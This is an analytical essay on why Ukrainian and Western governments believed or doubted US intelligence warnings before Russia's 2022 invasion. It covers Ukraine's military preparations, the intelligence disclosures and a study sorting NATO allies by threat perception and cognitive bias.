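General Valery Zaluzhny, who became commander-in-chief in July 2021, pressed for faster mobilisation but ran into what he called "political barriers". Ukraine took some steps openly. In September 2021 Zelensky obtained a pledge of 60 million dollars in military aid on a visit to Washington, Hinnant and colleagues report. On 1 January 2022 a law took effect re-establishing the Territorial Defence Forces, a force of local volunteers, but their training was slow and some were practising on wooden dummies.

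The more useful steps were secret. On 8 February the army began an exercise called "Snowstorm 2022", which gave Zaluzhny cover to move troops and hide aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems. About 110,000 soldiers were under arms, 45,000 of them at the front in the east. Zaluzhny shouted at his staff for an hour when he reviewed the first results. The manoeuvres had exposed serious gaps in the defence, and the army was short of ammunition, fuel, uniforms and body armour.

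About a week before the invasion, Ukraine's armed forces began moving ammunition out of their main depots, and they sped this up in the last three days. They dispersed their aircraft and air-defence systems only hours before the first strikes. RUSI found that Russia attacked 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites in the first 48 hours, but only about 10 per cent of its mobile ones. Moving the equipment caused little disruption and did not alarm the public, and it kept the Russian air force from controlling the sky.

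The government took the larger steps very late or not at all. Zelensky refused to move the government out of Kyiv, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelensky refused to leave Kyiv before war, tried to prevent panic*. On 22 February Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, gave Zelensky a report on a plan to assassinate him, but Zelensky did not believe it. Ukraine declared a state of emergency on 23 February, which Danilov described as a preventive measure to keep the country calm and the economy working. Full mobilisation began only after Russia attacked.

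Korotunenko presents Zaluzhny as preparing for a full-scale invasion while President Zelensky expected a bluff. Zaluzhny's secret preparations support this, but the position of his troops only partly does. More than ten combat brigades, about half of Ukraine's manoeuvre forces, were in the Donbas. Kyiv had one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades. No major formation covered the road from Gomel or the approach from Crimea, although the national defence plan called for one at Crimea. The reason for this gap was still under investigation when RUSI's study appeared. So Zaluzhny seems to have expected a bigger war than Zelensky did but, like the rest of the General Staff, to have expected it mainly in the east.

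Their later quarrel is a reason to treat both men's accounts with caution. Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhny in February 2024. Two years later, Zaluzhny said in an interview that the tension between them had surfaced almost as soon as the invasion began, and that dozens of officers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, had raided his office in the autumn of 2022, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's ousted army chief told the Associated Press he blames Zelensky* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine's former top commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi says he supports NATO* (2026) reports that Zelensky asked him in the summer of 2026 whether he would run for president if an election were held that autumn, and he said yes. Zaluzhny could gain votes from being remembered as the man who wanted to mobilise, and Zelensky from having kept the country calm.

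### The battle north of Kyiv

About seven hours before the attack, once it was clear that the main Russian force would come from Gomel and another through Chernihiv, the General Staff ordered units north. Many were still on the move when the fighting began and met the Russians in the open. Moving units from the south also left fewer troops to defend the coast.

RUSI puts the Russian advantage north of Kyiv at 12 to 1. This local advantage resulted from Russia's deception and Ukraine's choice of where to place its forces. Across the whole country, Russia had only about twice as many artillery pieces, 2,433 to 1,176.

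Russian strikes had destroyed two air-defence sites along the Dnieper, which opened a gap for an airborne assault from Belarus on Hostomel airport. Burns had named this airport to Zelensky six weeks earlier, but the assault still surprised the Ukrainian military, and many local units had gone east. The remaining defenders were short of men and ammunition and at first fell back. Ukrainian units then counter-attacked, and enough air defence had survived to threaten Russian aircraft. Russia kept sending in reinforcements and lost many of its best airborne troops. It never got the bridgehead it had planned to use for flying in soldiers and armour.

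When the *Post* asked Zelensky whether there should have been more troops at Hostomel, he answered, "Everything we had, it was there." The General Staff's own data contradict this, since half the manoeuvre brigades were in the Donbas. He also said Ukraine had known for months that Russia was practising the capture of airports. If that is true, it is even less clear why the approach from Gomel was open.

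RUSI credits the defence of Kyiv mainly to massed fire from the two artillery brigades. The General Staff had planned for an attack on the capital as a contingency, and that modest precaution proved decisive. According to CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, the Russians began to withdraw from the area in about April 2022.

### Would open mobilisation have saved more than it cost?

The interview made many Ukrainians angry. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported a wave of criticism unprecedented since the war began, from public figures, academics and people who described what they would have done differently had they known. Zelensky replied that Ukrainians had access to all the information available. But on 19 January he had told them in a video message to stay calm and not to believe rumours, and most people have no better source on the risk of war than their president. A family in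 a town on the road to Kyiv could have left for a few weeks with little harm to anyone else, and his argument about the currency does not justify giving people in such places no advice.

Mobilisation is a harder question. Ukraine's plans assumed that its troops in the Donbas would have to hold out for six weeks while the country fully mobilised. To finish by 24 February, Ukraine would have had to start by 13 January, the day after Burns described the Russian plan to Zelensky. Zelensky says the war cost the economy 5 to 7 billion dollars a month. At that rate, six weeks of mobilisation would have cost about 7 to 10 billion, which is probably an overestimate because a country mobilising in peacetime still has its ports and factories. At the same rate, starting in October, as his figure supposes, would have cost up to about 34 billion by the day of the attack.

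Preparing openly would have given Ukraine more soldiers for the north and the south. Russian planners thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, but the country had many trained veterans because short contracts and low pay had caused high turnover in the army. The turnover had also left the army short of specialists. It was already short of ammunition and body armour too, so it could not have turned every reservist into a useful soldier by February.

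The best argument for Zelensky is that Russia could have waited. In autumn 2021 its units had received orders to expect nine months away from their barracks. If Ukraine had mobilised in January 2022 and Putin had held off until the autumn, the economy might have lost around 50 billion dollars, at Zelensky's rate, before any fighting. A government can perhaps afford that once, but Moscow could have forced the same loss the following winter. So the case for mobilising in October 2021 was weak, especially for a president who thought war unlikely. It was much stronger after Burns's visit, and stronger still by mid-February, when mobilisation would have started too late to finish but would have cost only one or two billion dollars before the fighting began.

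Zelensky's economic argument does not apply to moving troops who were already in uniform. A brigade or two on the road from Gomel would not have frightened savers, and the February exercise could have served as cover. The General Staff left that road open because it expected the attack elsewhere. The economic argument therefore explains the lack of reservists better than it explains the 12 to 1 ratio. But the two were linked, because with more brigades the generals would have had less need to guess where the attack would come.

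### Warnings without weapons

Zelensky also complained that the governments warning him did not arm him. "Why do I need all these warnings?" he asked the *Post*. In Munich he had asked Harris whether she would impose sanctions or supply missiles and fighter jets if he agreed that an invasion was coming. The Americans answered that they could not punish a crime before anyone had committed it. Harris advised him to mobilise more troops and to decide who would govern if the Russians captured or killed him.

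By mid-February Western military aid amounted to about 1.5 billion dollars, roughly what Ukraine would lose in six to nine days of war at the rate Zelensky gave. Most of it was light equipment such as anti-tank missiles. A Ukrainian official could reasonably wonder how sure Washington was of an attack if this was all it sent. The Americans were sure, but they expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Danilov recalls being told that the country would fall in four or five days. Governments that expect a quick defeat see little point in sending heavy weapons that take months to learn to use.

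Ukraine's secrecy probably made this pessimism worse. The United States and Ukraine had worked together on intelligence since soon after 2014, as Jones describes, yet when General Milley asked to see Ukraine's defence plan, Zaluzhny gave him a false one. An official quoted in the Sun Journal said that the plans Kyiv shared "were military deception". Zaluzhny feared leaks with good reason, because Russia had penetrated the SBU, and several SBU officers defected early in the invasion. But the secrecy meant that the Americans were judging Ukraine's chances, and deciding what weapons to send, without knowing how Ukraine meant to fight.

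## Sharing the evidence, and why allies doubted it

Zaluzhny hid Ukraine's defence plan from the Americans, who themselves did not tell Ukraine, or most of their allies, how they had learned of Russia's war plan. Between October 2021 and February 2022 the Biden administration told other governments, and then the public, in some detail what it expected Russia to do, but showed them much less of the evidence.

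### From private briefings to public releases

Biden first tried to persuade his allies at the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October, where he gave the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy some details of the intelligence. Jones writes that all of them except the British prime minister found a Russian invasion implausible. On 2 November Blinken briefed Zelensky privately at the climate conference in Glasgow. Zelensky thought the information too vague, and felt that Washington would have sent better weapons long before if the danger were so pressing.

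In mid-November Haines went to Brussels to brief the North Atlantic Council, made up of the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. French and German officials raised doubts about Russia's motives and the size of its force, and others expected a limited attack at most. Some feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the invasion Haines was describing. The ambassadors of Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment. The doubters asked for more proof, and the Americans and British gave them some.

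After another month of briefings, and phone calls from Milley, Haines and Burns to their counterparts, the two camps still disagreed, but they settled on planning for an invasion in case the Americans were right. *Road to war* (Harris, DeYoung and colleagues, 2022), the *Washington Post*'s reconstruction of these months, gives Sullivan's description of the bargain: Washington would treat diplomacy as serious if the allies would take on the planning (also quoted in LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'*, 2022). The arrangement was clever because planning requires little confidence that an invasion is coming, and a doubtful government could do it without conceding the argument.

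Biden's officials published intelligence partly to persuade allies and partly to counter Russian deception. Several of them had served under Barack Obama in 2014, when Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea while Moscow denied that they were Russian. They expected Moscow to invent an excuse this time too, and thought fewer people would believe it if they had heard about it beforehand. The first release, to the *Post* on 3 December, was a trial run, and others followed in January and February.

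| Date | What US officials disclosed | Could outsiders check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Plan for an offensive on several fronts early in 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | Troops already in place, yes; the plan, no | Russia attacked on several fronts on 24 February |
| 14 January | Operatives in position to fake an attack on Russian forces or Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine | No | Russia blamed Ukraine for several incidents in February, including a car bombing |
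| 20 January | Russian intelligence recruiting Ukrainian officials, four of them named, to help run an occupied country | No | Russia never took Kyiv |
| 28 January | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border | Hospitals, partly; blood, no | Russia invaded four weeks later |
| 3 February | Plan to film a staged atrocity as a pretext | No | No such film is known to have appeared |
| 17 February | The steps by which Russia would justify and begin the war | Yes, within days | Most of them followed |

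Outsiders could check Russia's troop movements but not its plans, which the allies were arguing about. Blinken's forecast to the UN Security Council on 17 February was the only claim about those plans that the public could quickly test. He told the council that if Russia proved him wrong, his government would gladly accept the criticism.

### What the clearance step removed

Before each release, a team from several agencies picked out classified material that might spoil a Russian operation or discredit a Russian lie. It sent the material to the intelligence agencies, whose specialists decided what allies or the public could see and removed anything that would reveal how they had obtained it. The agencies also assigned extra staff to check that the rest was accurate. The agencies were uneasy about publishing some of their most sensitive material, but the White House argued that exposing Putin's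 plans early might deny him his excuse for war.

Agencies remove details about their sources before sharing a report, to protect those sources, but these are the details a sceptical reader most needs. Suppose an American report reads "Russia plans to seize Kyiv". The source might be a signed order, a general's remark to a friend, or a contingency plan that a staff officer wrote and nobody approved. An analyst would weigh these very differently, but once those details are gone, all three can result in the same sentence. The reader also can't tell whether five such reports come from five sources or from one, or how often the source has been right before.

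Huminski (2023) points out in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* that the United States did not share raw intercepts and agents' reports with many of its European allies, and that it restricts such material even within the Five Eyes. He considers this prudent but thinks it added to doubts in Paris and Berlin, whose own services probably had little access to the Kremlin. He also cites a former senior intelligence officer's view that agencies can go too far in protecting sources, because intelligence that nobody may use has little value.

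Washington's limits on sharing intelligence with Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, loosened as the invasion approached. In mid-November he asked State Department officials for details behind their warning of a large attack and got none. On the evening of 22 February, less than two days before the invasion, senior officials in Washington learned that it was about to begin and that Kuleba was still in the State Department building. Within 15 minutes, Brett Holmgren, the department's head of intelligence, had a version of the intelligence cleared for Kuleba, who said that it included the Russian units, their targets and the order in which they would act.

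Faster clearance might not have convinced Kyiv in November, though. Burns's warning about Hostomel airport in January was very specific, and Zelensky remained doubtful. He and others complained that the Americans would not say more about their sources, and a detail is persuasive only if the listener thinks its source was in a position to know it.

The same problem came up in public at the State Department's briefing on 3 February. The spokesman, Ned Price, said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses, actors playing mourners, and mock Ukrainian equipment, including Turkish-made drones. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked for the evidence. Price replied that he had just given it, since what he had read out was declassified intelligence. Lee called this an allegation and brought up the weapons never found in Iraq and the assurances that Kabul would not fall.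 Price suggested that anyone who doubted the American and British governments was free to find solace in what the Russians were saying.

This was a poor answer, since a person can doubt both governments. But Price had no good one, because producing a recording or a document would have helped Moscow work out how the Americans had got it. Britain said its own analysis supported the claim, but Britain and the United States shared so much intelligence that this was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

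Open sources could help only in part, because they showed where Russian units were but not what the Kremlin intended. Huminski says people even tracked units through soldiers' use of dating apps. Bellingcat investigates using public material and shows how it reached its conclusions, but groups like this persuade only people who trust them. Huminski expects their findings to carry much less weight in China, India and the global South.

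### Iraq, Kabul and Washington's motives

Blinken spoke in the same forum where one of his predecessors, Colin Powell, had argued on 5 February 2003 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. American and British troops found no stocks of them after the invasion. Blinken acknowledged that some people recalled "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out".

The failure over Iraq came partly from the intelligence and partly from how politicians used it. Members of the Bush administration who wanted war chose the reports that supported it. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry found that the government's public statements conveyed more certainty than the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. The earlier Butler Report recommended clearer "dividing lines between assessment and advocacy" and said that governments using intelligence in public should explain its limits. So an ally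 could respect the CIA's analysts and still wonder what the White House had left out of their work. France and Germany had opposed the 2003 war, and their officials could remember being right to resist an American briefing.

Sweijs and colleagues found that mistrust dating from 2003 affected how several European governments received the reports on Ukraine. Officials suspected that Washington was politicising its intelligence and antagonising Russia without good reason. A high-ranking French officer told the researchers the French thought the Americans were "telling us lies" about how precise their intelligence was, to push France into something very aggressive.

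The comparison with Iraq is weaker than the French government thought. In 2003 the United States was arguing for a war it wanted to fight, while in 2022 Biden had ruled out sending troops to Ukraine. The claims about Iraq's weapons were not disproved until Americans had occupied the country and searched it. If the forecast that Russia would invade that winter had been wrong, everyone would have known by spring without an investigation, and governments that exaggerate usually prefer claims that take longer to disprove.

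If no attack had come, Washington would have said that its warnings had deterred Putin. The forecast was therefore harder to prove wrong than it seemed, which is a reason to discount American certainty somewhat. But this doesn't explain why the Americans gave so many details to allies with their own intelligence services, when a well-informed ally might have been able to refute any one of them.

The memory of Afghanistan was much fresher. On 8 July 2021 Biden said it was highly unlikely that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. Kabul fell on 15 August, eleven weeks before he briefed allies in Rome. This made American judgement look unreliable, but Washington had underestimated how quickly the danger would arrive in Afghanistan, whereas in Iraq it had seen a threat that was not there. Together, the two cases were grounds for trusting American assessments less in general. Allies should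 therefore have allowed for errors in both directions, including the possibility that Russia was more dangerous than Washington thought.

The Americans' misjudgment of how quickly Kabul would fall in 2021 was a good reason to question their forecast that Ukraine would collapse within days, but it had little to do with whether they had read Putin's plans correctly. Yet most of the doubters cited Kabul as a reason to reject the forecast of an attack, and several accepted the forecast of a quick defeat.

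### When the dates passed

Jones describes American officials warning of an attack in general terms in December, then mentioning particular dates, then giving a vaguer range after a date had passed, and finally refusing to name one. He notes that this led to worries about "crying wolf". Biden had told allied leaders only that an attack might come on 16 February, but the date reached the press, and many readers paid little attention to the word "might".

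How much a missed date should lower anyone's estimate depends on how much of the forecast rested on that date. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally accepts an 80 per cent chance of invasion, with 20 points for 16 February and 60 for the weeks after. The other 20 points are for no invasion. If there is no attack on the 16th, 60 of the remaining 80 points are for an invasion, so the chance falls only slightly, to 75 per cent. But if the ally understood the warning as 60 points for the 16th and 20 for later, only 20 of the remaining 40 points are for an invasion, and the chance falls to 50 per cent.

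The intelligence was closer to the first reading, since it indicated that Putin had not yet settled on a day. Officials could have protected themselves by saying how likely an attack was on that day and how likely in the following month, because people who hear only a date may take a quiet day as proof that the warning was wrong. The missed date gave Zelensky one more reason to doubt the warnings. It probably mattered less in Paris and Berlin, where officials already doubted that Russia would invade when the date was named.

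Blinken has since said he is convinced that publishing the intelligence delayed the invasion. Jones also thinks it did, by making Russia's leaders uncertain about their own security. He cites intercepts suggesting that Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans in public. If Blinken and Jones are right, the Americans lost credibility over 16 February because their warning had worked. However, anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Attack dates often slip for ordinary reasons, as Grabo's figures show, and the Russian army was badly organised. Internal Russian messages about why the date changed would be good evidence, but none are public.

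### What the campaign achieved

Officials and scholars disagree about what the releases were for, so it is hard to say whether they succeeded. Huminski thinks they were meant mainly to convince allies and only secondarily to deter Moscow. But Blinken told the Security Council that he had come to prevent a war, and Price said the purpose of revealing the staged-video plan was to dissuade Russia. Huminski's account makes the campaign look better, and people gave that account more often once the war had started.

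Disclosure did not stop the invasion. Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, whom Jones cites, call the publication of secrets to put pressure on an opponent "coercive disclosure". It works by embarrassing the opponent or spoiling an operation that depends on secrecy. Putin expected to win within days and to withstand the sanctions, so embarrassment mattered little to him compared with what he hoped to gain. A large ground attack also depends less on secrecy than an assassination or a sabotage raid does, so the armoured columns could still drive to Kyiv after the Americans had described the route. Jones concludes that people who blame the releases for failing to deter Putin expect too much of them. Huminski goes further and doubts that anything short of Ukraine's capitulation would have dissuaded him.

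The effect on Russia's pretexts is less clear. Huminski writes that the warnings may have prevented some of the provocations Moscow had planned, because a fake attack is less useful once people expect it. But this assumes that Russia needed a pretext and that the West was its intended audience. A film of a staged atrocity might have been for Russian viewers, who were unlikely to have heard Ned Price. Russian officials may also have discussed the film and dropped it for other reasons. The releases did give foreign governments and newsrooms a reason to distrust Russian claims in the week before the invasion, when Moscow accused Ukraine of a car bombing and of planning a radioactive incident.

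The strongest claims for the campaign are about how the allies responded. Several governments had agreed on financial sanctions and trade restrictions days before the invasion, and within two days of it they were sending more weapons. Burns said in April 2022 that allied leaders had told him the credibility of American intelligence helped to cement NATO's solidarity. He was praising his own side's work, and the invasion would have united the allies to some degree without any warnings. But the warnings could plausibly have helped, because officials need weeks to work out which banks to cut off and how to limit the damage at home, and the allies had begun that work in late 2021. If so, most of the credit belongs to the private briefings and to Sullivan's bargain, which let sceptics prepare. The public releases may have mattered more to voters and parliaments, whose support governments needed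 for sanctions that would also hurt their own economies.

Huminski calls the attempt to shape opinion in the rest of the world markedly less successful. He is most concerned about China and India, which kept close relations with Moscow.

Outsiders can't measure how many sources the campaign lost. Russian counterintelligence could learn from every release which conversations or documents to investigate. If Moscow then arrested an agent or changed a code, the Americans would see only that their information had stopped, and they would have every reason not to admit it. The releases also hurt Russia, whose security services had to spend time looking for leaks and may have come to distrust loyal officers. Huminski argues that the administration put using the intelligence ahead of protecting its sources because the threat was urgent. That choice is easier to defend for a warning of a major war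 than for routine diplomacy, since a source on Russia's invasion plan is much less useful once the invasion has begun.

### Lessons, and releases on weaker evidence

Jones published his monograph in July 2026, four years after these events, and relied on public, mostly American and British, sources. He concludes that disclosure on this scale will probably not become normal, because governments fear for their intelligence sources. Burns said in September 2022 that disclosure should be "the exception, not the rule", since careless handling is the surest way to lose good intelligence. Jones still expects governments to publish secrets when doing so helps to win over foreign opinion or makes an opponent's covert plan unusable.

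His second lesson is that intelligence agencies have to keep changing how they work. He finds that the American agencies had all seven qualities that a study by Sebastiaan Rietjens and colleagues associates with innovative intelligence organisations, including a clear strategy, expertise, the ability to learn from experience, and a willingness to take risks. His best evidence is that the CIA rebuilt its work on Russia after 2014 and formed a close partnership with Ukrainian intelligence, and that in 2021 the agencies set up a quick way to clear secrets for sharing. His general claim is less convincing, because someone who starts from a success can usually find the qualities he is looking for. The same agencies, with the same strategy and culture, badly misjudged how the war would go.

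Later releases show why the exception needs limits. In April 2022 NBC News reported that US officials had released some claims about the war based on evidence they had little confidence in. One was that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. Officials told NBC they had no evidence that Russia had moved such weapons near Ukraine, and that they had released the claim to deter Russia from using them. An allegation that Russia had asked China for military help also lacked hard evidence.

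There is a case for publishing a weak warning when the harm would be terrible and publishing has little downside. The problem is presenting it as confidently as a strong one. Allies who had just come to trust American disclosures could not tell which warnings were weak. The Butler Report had found the same fault in the case for war in Iraq. The Biden administration adopted eight principles for releasing intelligence in support of diplomacy. Under them, according to Jones, a release should serve a defined policy, add something that open sources don't provide, be convincing and trustworthy, and be worth the risk to sources. But none of the eight, as he lists them, requires officials to state how confident the agencies are.

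## Testing the explanations for the split

The Iraq war helps to explain why French officers doubted the American warnings, but Zelensky doubted them too, for reasons that had little to do with Iraq. An explanation for the split has to fit both the governments that believed the warnings and those that didn't. The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 study that Sweijs and colleagues wrote for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research institute, with sponsorship from the Dutch defence ministry. They compared most of NATO's members, then looked closely at NATO headquarters and the governments of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands.

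### How the study sorted the allies

The researchers coded public statements and government documents from 1 January to 17 February 2022. For each country they recorded whether its leaders thought a full-scale invasion was likely, whether they saw Russia as a threat to their own state's survival, and what support they had given or promised to Ukraine. The results chapter, *Western Perceptions* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), divides the allies into four groups.

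| Group | Expected a full-scale invasion | Saw Russia as an existential threat | Gave or promised weapons | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | No | No | No | Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Türkiye |
| Deer | Yes | Yes | No | Norway, Romania |
| Buzzards | Yes | No | Yes | Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, United States |
| Wolves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |

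All six governments that saw Russia as an existential threat expected the invasion. Only four of the other sixteen did, and three of those four belong to the Five Eyes. So all but one of the ten governments that expected the invasion, the Czech Republic, either feared for their own survival or had privileged access to American intelligence. But the coders judged both how threatened a government felt and whether it expected an invasion from the same weeks of statements, and a minister who sounded alarmed about one would usually sound alarmed about the other.

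The coding is also cruder than the table suggests. The researchers first sorted forecasts into "unlikely", "likely, small-scale" and "likely, full-scale", then merged the first two, so a government that expected an attack only on the Donbas counts the same as one that expected no attack. Italy's foreign minister told parliament two weeks before the invasion that the risk of a full-scale attack seemed to be shrinking, though Italy did not rule out a limited one. Portugal's foreign minister said only that diplomacy was still under way, which is barely a forecast. Both countries are coded as Doves. The other group includes Norway, whose intelligence service had found "a real risk" of invasion, and Estonia, whose spy chief expected the Russians to avoid large cities.

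Sweijs and colleagues acknowledge that public statements did not allow a finer scale. Politicians also use such statements to influence others. Lithuania's foreign minister, who wanted sanctions, had reason to sound more worried than he was, and Macron, who wanted Putin to keep talking, had reason to sound less worried. About half of the underlying material was not in English, and the researchers used machine translation for languages other than Dutch, French and German. Machine translation is adequate for telling alarm from calm, but less so for telling "possible" from "likely".

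### Seven biases

To find out why governments misjudged the threat, the researchers interviewed 44 officials between March 2024 and January 2025. The officials had worked for presidents, prime ministers, NATO's secretary-general, ministries, or embassies in Russia and Ukraine. The researchers searched the transcripts for fourteen biases from the literature on decision-making, and seven stood out.

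Some of these biases arise from memory. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind, and few Western European officials could remember a large war on their continent. The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging a case by how much it resembles earlier ones. Russia had taken small pieces of its neighbours in 2008 and 2014, so a Dutch diplomat expected "cutting off a bit more of the salami slicing". Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of meeting evidence that contradicts a belief. People often relieve it by explaining the evidence away. A high-ranking Dutch officer said that his colleagues ruled out an invasion "because we did not want it to happen".

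Mirror-imaging occurred at NATO headquarters as well as in national capitals. One official there recalled that intelligence briefers would show the images and the numbers, and then someone would ask why Putin would do this. The last three biases have more to do with what officials were willing to propose. Leaders with a poliheuristic bias rule out any option that would do them too much political damage at home before they compare the rest. People caught in groupthink keep quiet to stay in step with colleagues or superiors. Self-deterrence means holding back for fear of a reaction that the opponent may never have threatened. Shortly before the invasion, Dutch officials argued about whether sniper rifles were offensive or defensive weapons, and one of them now finds that discussion surreal.

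The quotations show that officials thought in these ways, but not how much it mattered. Sweijs and colleagues leave to later research how large each bias's effect was, how the biases rank and how they interacted. The interviews also took place two to three years after the invasion, so an official who had good reasons in January 2022 for putting the risk at 30 per cent may now remember those reasons as a failure to see the danger. And researchers looking for biases will have trouble recognising a sound judgement that turned out wrong.

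Some of the study's labels also overlap. A French officer remarked that civilian experts at a wargame thought a large invasion very unlikely, and the study uses this as evidence of both the poliheuristic bias and the representativeness heuristic. The experts' reason, that Russia could not install a puppet government in Kyiv, fits neither label well.

The finding that most weakens the study's own argument is that the biases were also present in London and Washington. Some of Boris Johnson's closest advisers doubted a full-scale war until late in the crisis. A former senior American official said that in early February there were still "big questions" about whether Putin would go beyond a partial attack. British military planners left out options they expected their general to reject, until he told them to put everything back and give him the scariest one they could find. The presence of a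 bias therefore cannot explain who believed the warnings and who doubted them, although its strength might, or how readily people corrected it. The study included no interviews in Tallinn or Warsaw, which could have shown whether officials who were right reasoned any differently.

Doubt may also have needed less explaining than the study assumes. Sweijs and colleagues argue that Russia's threat met all three standard tests of credibility, since Moscow had stated its interest in Ukraine, had the forces, and had used force before. They add that a credible threat does not necessarily mean an attack is likely. Russia had met much the same tests in April 2021 and did not attack, though it withdrew only part of its force.

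### Five explanations and the cases they miss

The seven biases reduce to three if those that work in similar ways are combined. Access to evidence and closeness to Russia are two other possible explanations. None of the five fits every government.

| Explanation | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The United States, Britain and Canada shared intelligence and believed the warnings | The Baltic states and Poland believed without being in the Five Eyes; France tracked the same troops and doubted |
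| Mirror-imaging | France, Germany, the Netherlands and Zelensky thought a war would be senseless and doubted it | American officials also thought it senseless and forecast it anyway |
| Distrust of the source | France, and to some extent Germany, remembered Iraq | Britain had been as wrong as Washington about Iraq and believed; Ukraine doubted mainly for other reasons |
| Cost of believing | Germany stood to lose cheap gas, and Ukraine its investors | Poland and the Baltic states had a great deal to fear from a war and believed; France had less trade at stake than Germany and doubted |
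| Closeness to Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland knew Russian rule and believed | Ukraine was closest of all and doubted; Canada is far away and believed |

Access to intelligence explains governments' certainty better than it explains their alarm. The Americans and British knew which airport Russia planned to seize, and governments outside the Five Eyes could not have worked that out alone. But a government did not need to know the Russian plan to be worried, and knowing part of it did not worry everyone. Zelensky, for example, learned the name of the airport from Burns six weeks before the attack.

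Mirror-imaging accounts for more of the doubters than any other explanation in the table. It is less useful for explaining why some people overcame it. Jake Sullivan thought an invasion would be senseless but still predicted it because he had evidence of a plan. So the danger is letting one's own view of what is sensible outweigh evidence of what the other side is doing. Ukraine's General Staff made a different mistake. It expected an attack but misread its own intercepts and misjudged where the main assault would come.

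Distrust of American intelligence also leaves some of the split unexplained. A former Dutch officer blamed Iraq for French and German reluctance to trust that intelligence, but his own government doubted the warnings too. Distrust cannot explain why many scholars forecast peace, since they relied on public information rather than the CIA.

In a January 2022 survey, 81 per cent of Dutch people worried about Russian aggression, but they were divided over a forceful response, especially where energy imports were concerned. This is a problem for the explanation that governments doubted the warnings because acting on them would be costly, since people can believe in a danger and still not want to pay for a response. Official statements from that winter often mix the two judgments, so a minister who says that an invasion is unlikely may mean only that he doesn't want to pay to prevent one. Concern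 about consequences at home can also lead a government to act. The Czech defence minister, Jana Černochová, cited the refugees who might arrive if the crisis worsened as a reason for sending Ukraine artillery ammunition.

Closeness to Russia means too many things to be one explanation. Sweijs and colleagues write that governments near Russia saw the danger, but that governments with closer ties to Russia did not. The Czech Republic and Slovakia were one country when Soviet troops invaded in 1968, but in 2022 the Czechs expected a full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Slovaks, who border Ukraine, did not. Bitter experience of Russia was not enough either. Russia's downing of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 killed 196 Dutch citizens, and the Netherlands is nonetheless a Dove.

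Knowing Russia well did not prevent the mistake either. In The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022), Ivan Timofeev, who heads the Russian International Affairs Council, recalled that most experts in Russia and abroad had thought a full-scale operation extremely unlikely, and that people had laughed off the warnings as another Russophobic campaign.

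Combinations of explanations fit the split better than any single one. Mirror-imaging and distrust fit France, and mirror-imaging and cost fit Germany. Either access or fear fits nearly all the governments that believed the warnings. But with five explanations and so few governments, some combination will fit almost any pattern, so these pairings are best treated as guesses that the archives may one day test.

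### The crossed error

Governments and experts had to judge whether Russia would attack and whether it could win. Many of them got one right and the other wrong. The experts at the French wargames saw that Russia could not install a government in Kyiv and concluded that it would not try. The Americans were sure that Russia would attack but wrongly thought it would take Kyiv within days.

The two answers are connected if we assume Putin knew his army's real strength, because he would then be less likely to attack with a weak army than with a strong one. Analysts who overrated the Russian army therefore had less reason to doubt an attack, and because Putin overrated it too, their mistake made him easier to predict. To predict the attack, analysts who understood how badly an occupation would go also had to see that Putin didn't understand this. The Americans had the war plan as well, so their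 forecast didn't depend on sharing Putin's mistake, but their view of the Russian army gave them one less reason to question the plan.

The pattern has exceptions. In January 2022, French officers came to expect a quick Russian victory but still doubted that Putin would attack. Most of the forecasters surveyed in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* did not think Ukraine could stop a Russian advance on Kyiv. They expected peace because of what they thought would follow such an advance. Gustav Gressel, one of the experts who warned Germany, got both questions right in December 2021, so an outside analyst could take the extra step.

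Some forecasters had the necessary facts but didn't predict an invasion. Timofeev wrote in 2021 that earlier Western sanctions had been "insufficient" and that the Kremlin saw no major checks on a new campaign, but he still thought the costs made an invasion unlikely. Driedger and Polianskii suggest that the costs of a war were well documented, while there was little evidence before 2022 that Russia's leaders would miscalculate on this scale. It was easy to treat that lack of evidence as evidence that they wouldn't. The forecasts that did better considered several causes and stated their assumptions. This matches earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that forecasters who draw on many ideas tend to be more accurate than those who rely on one big idea.

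Each side was right about one question and wrong about another, which makes it harder to learn whom to trust next time. A minister who remembers only that the Americans were right about the invasion and the doubters were wrong may give too much weight to the Americans' judgement of armies and dismiss the doubters' analysis of the costs, which was the best part of their work.

### One warning, several readers

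Mirror-imaging and distrust affect an estimate at different points. An analyst who thinks a war would make no sense starts with a low probability of one, while an analyst who distrusts the source gives the new evidence less weight.

Two officials can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether an invasion is likely. Suppose the evidence is 20 times more likely to exist if Russia is planning an invasion than if it isn't. An official who initially puts the chance of an invasion at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four, multiplies those odds by 20 and gets five to one, or 83 per cent. An official who thinks an invasion would be madness and starts at 2 per cent, or odds of one to 49, gets 20 to 49, or 29 per cent.

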